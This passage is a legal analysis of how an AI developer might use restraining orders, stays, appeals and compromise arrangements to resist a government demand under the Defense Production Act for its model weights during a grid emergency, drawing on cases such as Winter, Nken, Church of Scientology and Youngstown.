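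The difference between a temporary restraining order (TRO) and a Section 705 stay matters because of the criminal penalty. A TRO stops officials from enforcing the order to hand over the weights but leaves that order in effect. If an appeals court later threw out the TRO, prosecutors might argue that the developer had been breaking the law all along, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether that argument is valid. A stay suspends the duty to deliver the weights, so the developer would not be violating the order by keeping them. Rule 65 also requires a plaintiff to post security against the cost of a wrongful injunction, which Section 705 does not. Judges often set a token amount in suits against the government, but government lawyers could demand a large one if a delay might prolong a blackout.

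The developer should ask for a ruling by about hour 48, which leaves a day to appeal. Appeals courts normally do not review decisions on temporary restraining orders, but they make an exception when a refusal amounts to denying an injunction for good. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (May 2025), the government was preparing to deport detainees under the Alien Enemies Act, and the trial judge had left their emergency request unanswered for more than 14 hours. The Supreme Court treated the silence as a refusal that the detainees could appeal.

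Many emergency cases pause by agreement because government lawyers promise that the government won't act before the hearing. The developer should ask for that promise in its first phone call with them. A refusal is good evidence that the harm is imminent.

### The four-part test

To get a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, the developer must meet the test in the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). It must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest.

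The government will rely heavily on *Winter* because the Navy won. Environmental groups had sued over sonar training off southern California, which they believed injured whales and other marine mammals. A trial judge imposed six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two of them. Without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law, the Supreme Court lifted both because the Navy's need to train crews to find enemy submarines plainly outweighed the groups' interests.

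On the first factor, the judge has to predict who will win the argument over the DPA. After *Loper Bright*, the judge cannot avoid this by accepting the official's reading. The company has the slightly better reading on Version B, but that may not be enough for a judge who has had only one night to read the statute. Holtzoff thought the scope of the President's power to requisition supplies was too important to decide "summarily" on a request for a TRO.

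The developer should therefore begin with its simplest argument, that Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse to provide an item it makes only for its own use. A judge can accept that without deciding how far the DPA reaches. The developer might gain only a few days, since Commerce can issue a directive overriding the refusal, but it most needs protection during those days. It can then raise the major questions doctrine and the lapse of the requisition power as further reasons to doubt the order.

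The choice of court also affects how strong the statutory argument must be. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lets a judge grant an injunction when a plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the law and the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Version B almost certainly raises serious questions. Justice Ginsburg defended such a sliding scale in her *Winter* dissent, but judges in Washington, D.C., are less sure that it is still valid after *Winter*, which gives a developer another reason to sue in California.

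Irreparable harm is the developer's best factor if it describes the harm correctly. In *Winter*, the Court rejected a standard that required only a "possibility" of harm. If the developer mainly argues that spies might steal the government's copy, the government will call that speculative. A better argument is that the developer will lose exclusive control of the weights, which is certain to happen on delivery. The developer should also limit what it says about lost revenue, since that kind of harm did not win Anthropic its stay in the D.C. Circuit.

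In *Nken*, the Court held that deportation is not automatically an irreparable harm, because people who win their cases can come back and recover their immigration status. A developer that has handed over its weights cannot recover exclusive control of them in the same way, even if it wins.

The government would reply that a copy on a classified network is not public. It could cite the DPA's confidentiality rule, which restricts publication of confidential information. But that rule covers only what the government obtains under the DPA's information-gathering power, and the President can lift it by finding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The rule also doesn't restrict the government's own use of the model.

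The remaining two factors merge when the government is the opposing party, as *Nken* explains. The government is strongest here because part of the country has no power and a senior official will swear that the model could help restore it. The Court wrote in *Winter* that military interests do not always prevail, but it also faulted the lower courts for dismissing senior officers' specific predictions about how the restrictions would affect training.

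The developer has two answers. First, the groups in *Winter* claimed that the Navy owed them an environmental study, so an order limiting sonar went well beyond that right. The developer claims that the government has no right to a copy, and an order blocking the government from taking one matches that claim exactly. Second, the developer is offering priority access, so the judge should weigh only what a copy would add to that access. A copy adds little if the link to the data center works, but a great deal if the link is down and engineers are trying to restart the grid. In that second case, most judges would want the government to have the model in some form.

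Timing hurts the developer on these factors. The government's need is greatest in the first days, when the judge knows least, and it may fade as the power comes back. Judge Lin rejected the Pentagon's security claim against Anthropic, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported, but only after more than five months. A judge who wrongly refuses a TRO during the blackout cannot correct the mistake when better evidence arrives.

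### Weeks 1 to 4 and the secret evidence

If the developer gets its TRO, both sides have two to four weeks to prepare for the preliminary injunction hearing. Most of the evidence will be declarations, which are sworn written statements. The government needs one from an official who can explain why priority access is not enough. The developer needs one from an engineer who can explain why nobody could verify that a copy had been deleted, and another on how quickly the developer could serve the government's requests.

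Because the main dispute is over the meaning of a statute, the developer could also ask the judge to combine the injunction hearing with the trial and decide the whole case at once, as Rule 65 allows. The steel companies wanted an early trial too, but the Justice Department said it needed more time, so Judge David Pine told the companies to file for preliminary injunctions instead. The Supreme Court still settled the constitutional question, using the record from the preliminary injunction stage.

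Some evidence about the attack will be classified. The government can ask the judge to read it without showing it to the developer or its lawyers, and courts have often agreed to this in cases about sanctions and terrorist designations. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that officials had violated a charity's right to due process by relying on secret evidence without trying to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. A developer that already works on classified networks probably has people with clearances, so it should ask for this kind of access on the first day.

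The state secrets privilege works differently because it removes evidence from the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Court held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose military secrets. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter.

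That privilege is awkward for a government that wants the weights, because if officials withhold their evidence about the attack, they cannot use it to show why they need a copy. They would normally prefer to show it to the judge alone. The privilege would be more useful against a retaliation claim, because the developer would need the officials' internal messages to prove its case. It should have little effect on the central question, because the meaning of "materials" in a 1950 statute is not secret.

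Secrets can make a fair decision impossible. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled contract for a stealth aircraft, the courts could not decide who was at fault without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood. A similar result in a dispute over weights would favor the developer if it had not yet delivered them and the government if it had.

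### Middle courses

A judge can order something between giving the government a copy of the model and denying it all access. Section 705 of the APA lets a court attach conditions to a stay, and judges can tailor injunctions in much the same way.

The simplest middle course is sealed storage. A federal judge used it in a dispute over tapes of conversations between Church of Scientology officials and their lawyers. After the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had copied the tapes, the judge issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) requiring it to file its copies and all related notes with the court. For model weights, the equivalent would be an encrypted drive in a secure vault, with the key kept elsewhere. This would preserve the dispute for the court to decide, but the engineers repairing the grid couldn't use the weights in the meantime.

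Escrow adds a way to release the copy. A neutral custodian holds the encrypted drive, and the judge splits the key among the developer, the official and a court-appointed technical expert, so that any two of them can open it. If the link to the data center failed, the official and the expert could unlock the copy within minutes. The government would object that it still depended on someone else's consent, and that the copy would soon be out of date. The developer would worry that thieves would have one more place to steal the weights from.

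Under supervised use, the developer's staff would install the model on machines at a government site and keep the weights encrypted. Government engineers could use the model there, but only to restore the grid, and the machines would log their activity. This arrangement would keep working if the site lost its outside connection. It depends on hardware that prevents copying and on an inspector both sides trust.

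A judge could also order the developer to provide access to the model instead of a copy of the weights. That would be Version A with extra guarantees, such as reserved computing capacity, a backup satellite link and engineers on call. Because the DPA clearly covers priority access, the judge would not need to read the statute more broadly than its text supports, and the developer would have no good reason to refuse.

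Supervised use is probably the best of these for Version B, because it meets the government's strongest reason for wanting a copy and leaves the developer in control of the file. The developer should propose it in its first filing. The developer may fear that the offer will look like an admission that it can supply the weights, but *Winter* helps with that too. The Navy had accepted four of the six restrictions on its sonar, and the Court refused to treat that as proof that the other two were harmless.

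Any order should also bar officials from getting the weights indirectly, through the cloud partner, and should cover every agency that might receive them. The government might object that this is too broad after *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (June 2025), in which the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* (2025) defines these as orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued.

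*CASA* hardly affects a suit by a single developer. The Court held that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give each plaintiff complete relief, and complete relief for the developer means that no official gets its weights by any route. A rival that received a similar order would have to sue for itself rather than rely on the first company's victory.

### Once the government has a copy

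If the judge refuses a TRO and the developer delivers the weights on the third day, the government might argue that the case is moot, meaning that a court can no longer do anything useful about it. The leading answer to that argument comes from the Scientology dispute. The IRS went to court for the tapes again, this time to enforce a summons, and won. The church appealed but could not get a stay, and the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court dismissed the case as moot.

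In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stevens wrote that a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, even though it could not undo what the agents had already learned. That partial remedy was enough to keep the case from being moot. The church could continue its case even though a court clerk had handed over the tapes, so a developer could continue its lawsuit even if its cloud partner had delivered the weights.

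A partial remedy is less useful for weights than it was for the tapes. By the time the court rules, government engineers might have fine-tuned several new versions of the model. They might also have used its outputs to train a separate model that contains none of the original weights. An order to destroy "copies" might not cover the new versions or the separate model, so the developer should ask for an order that covers anything the government made from its model.

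The developer would also want an order forbidding further use of what the government had learned. In a footnote, Stevens noted the possible objection that a court issuing such an order might be giving advice on a hypothetical question, since nobody could be sure that the IRS would use the information. The developer is in a better position if the government is already running the model, because the use is then no longer hypothetical.

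A judge could enforce a deletion order by requiring sworn statements from the officials who held the weights and punishing false ones. That might deter officials from deliberately keeping a copy, but it would not uncover one overlooked in a backup. The lawsuit would still continue, and the developer might win a ruling that would help it fight the next demand.

### Appeals at emergency speed

The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately and ask for a stay in the meantime. Under *Nken*, a court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. If the developer won the injunction, the government, as the applicant, must show that waiting would cause it irreparable harm.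 An arrangement that lets the government use the model without taking the weights helps the developer here, because it weakens the government's claim of harm.

If the developer lost, it would be in a harder position, because it would be asking the appeals court for protection that the trial judge had refused, and courts grant that less readily than a stay. Section 705 of the APA offers another route, because it also lets an appeals court postpone an agency's action.

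Even a short stay of the injunction could end the dispute in practice if the developer had to deliver the weights during it. Appeals courts often suspend a ruling for a few days while they read the papers, which is harmless in most cases. In 1952, the U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington suspended the steel injunction for 48 hours. The majority saw "at least a serious question" about whether Judge Pine was right, and it wanted to prevent irreparable injury from enforcing his ruling too soon. A developer could use the same reasoning to keep its injunction in place, since delivery can't be undone.

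The developer should also ask that any stay continue to forbid copying. The appeals court attached no conditions to its stay in 1952, although the judges argued over whether to stop the government from raising wages while it held the mills. The Supreme Court added a ban on raises on 3 May. According to Korman, the companies and the union had just reached an agreement in principle at the White House. When news of the Court's order arrived, the companies stopped making concessions, because the government could no longer impose a raise. A ban on copying might similarly push the government toward a deal on supervised use.

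The final step is the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices decide urgent requests on short written arguments, usually without a hearing. Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024) that the Court follows the *Nken* principles when deciding these requests. But The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that the Court rarely explains its reasoning.

The most worrying example for a developer is the Supreme Court's decision in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). Two unions and an advocacy group had sued to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) away from Social Security records. In a 145-page opinion, a trial judge limited their access instead of barring it. DOGE staff could see anonymized records after training and background checks, and particular people's records if they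 explained in writing why they needed them. The full Fourth Circuit voted 9–6 to leave that order in force.

The Supreme Court suspended the order on 6 June 2025, using two sentences to explain how the four factors applied. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the government had never shown what harm it would suffer by waiting, even though the trial judge had repeatedly asked. So the government may not need much evidence to defeat even a carefully designed compromise. In July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court added that its emergency orders should inform how lower courts handle similar cases.

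The developer can distinguish the Social Security case because the agency there already held the records, and the dispute was over which of its staff could see them. A demand for weights takes property from a private owner that has never given it to the government. The developer should also make sure that the trial judge writes clear findings about why handing over a copy can't be undone, since the justices may have only a few days to read them.

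### What Youngstown decided

Truman or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices on the Court in 1952, and most people expected them to uphold the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supported the order. The country was at war and had suffered more than 108,000 casualties, but Black wrote that taking private property to keep production going was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities.

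Truman's lawyers did not rely on any statute. The DPA's requisition title was still in force, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Holmes Baldridge of the Justice Department also hurt the government's case by telling Judge Pine that elections and impeachment were the only limits on the President's emergency power, a claim so broad that it dismayed Truman's own administration. A lawyer defending Version B would do better to argue only about the DPA.

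In a concurring opinion that courts and historians have probably quoted more than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. A seizure under a statute would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions and the widest latitude of judicial ...". If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. A President has the least power when acting against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to take property and Truman had not used them.

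Version A falls within Congress's authorization. The government would say the same of Version B and quote Jackson's "widest latitude". The developer would answer that this latitude applies only if Congress authorized the action, which is the point in dispute. The developer would also argue that if the DPA does not cover the weights, Version B belongs in the same category as the steel seizure, because Congress ended the requisition power and put conditions on the seizure powers in other statutes. That argument is even stronger against Version C, which gives the government sole custody.

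If the emergency is an attack on the grid, the government has a serious reply. Justice Harold Burton, one of the six in the majority, stressed that the steel strike was unlike "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and left open what a President could do about one. Justice Tom Clark, another of the six, thought the President had extensive power in a grave emergency unless Congress had laid down a procedure for it. So *Youngstown* does not rule out some presidential power to respond to a foreign attack without a statute. But Jackson doubted that a commander in chief could seize property merely because it was "important or even essential" to the military, and Congress did lay down a procedure for obtaining supplies, in the DPA.

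A judge would probably not reach this question under the example order, because the official cited only the DPA. It would arise only if the President issued a new order relying on the Constitution, as Truman's did, and the developer then asked for a second TRO.
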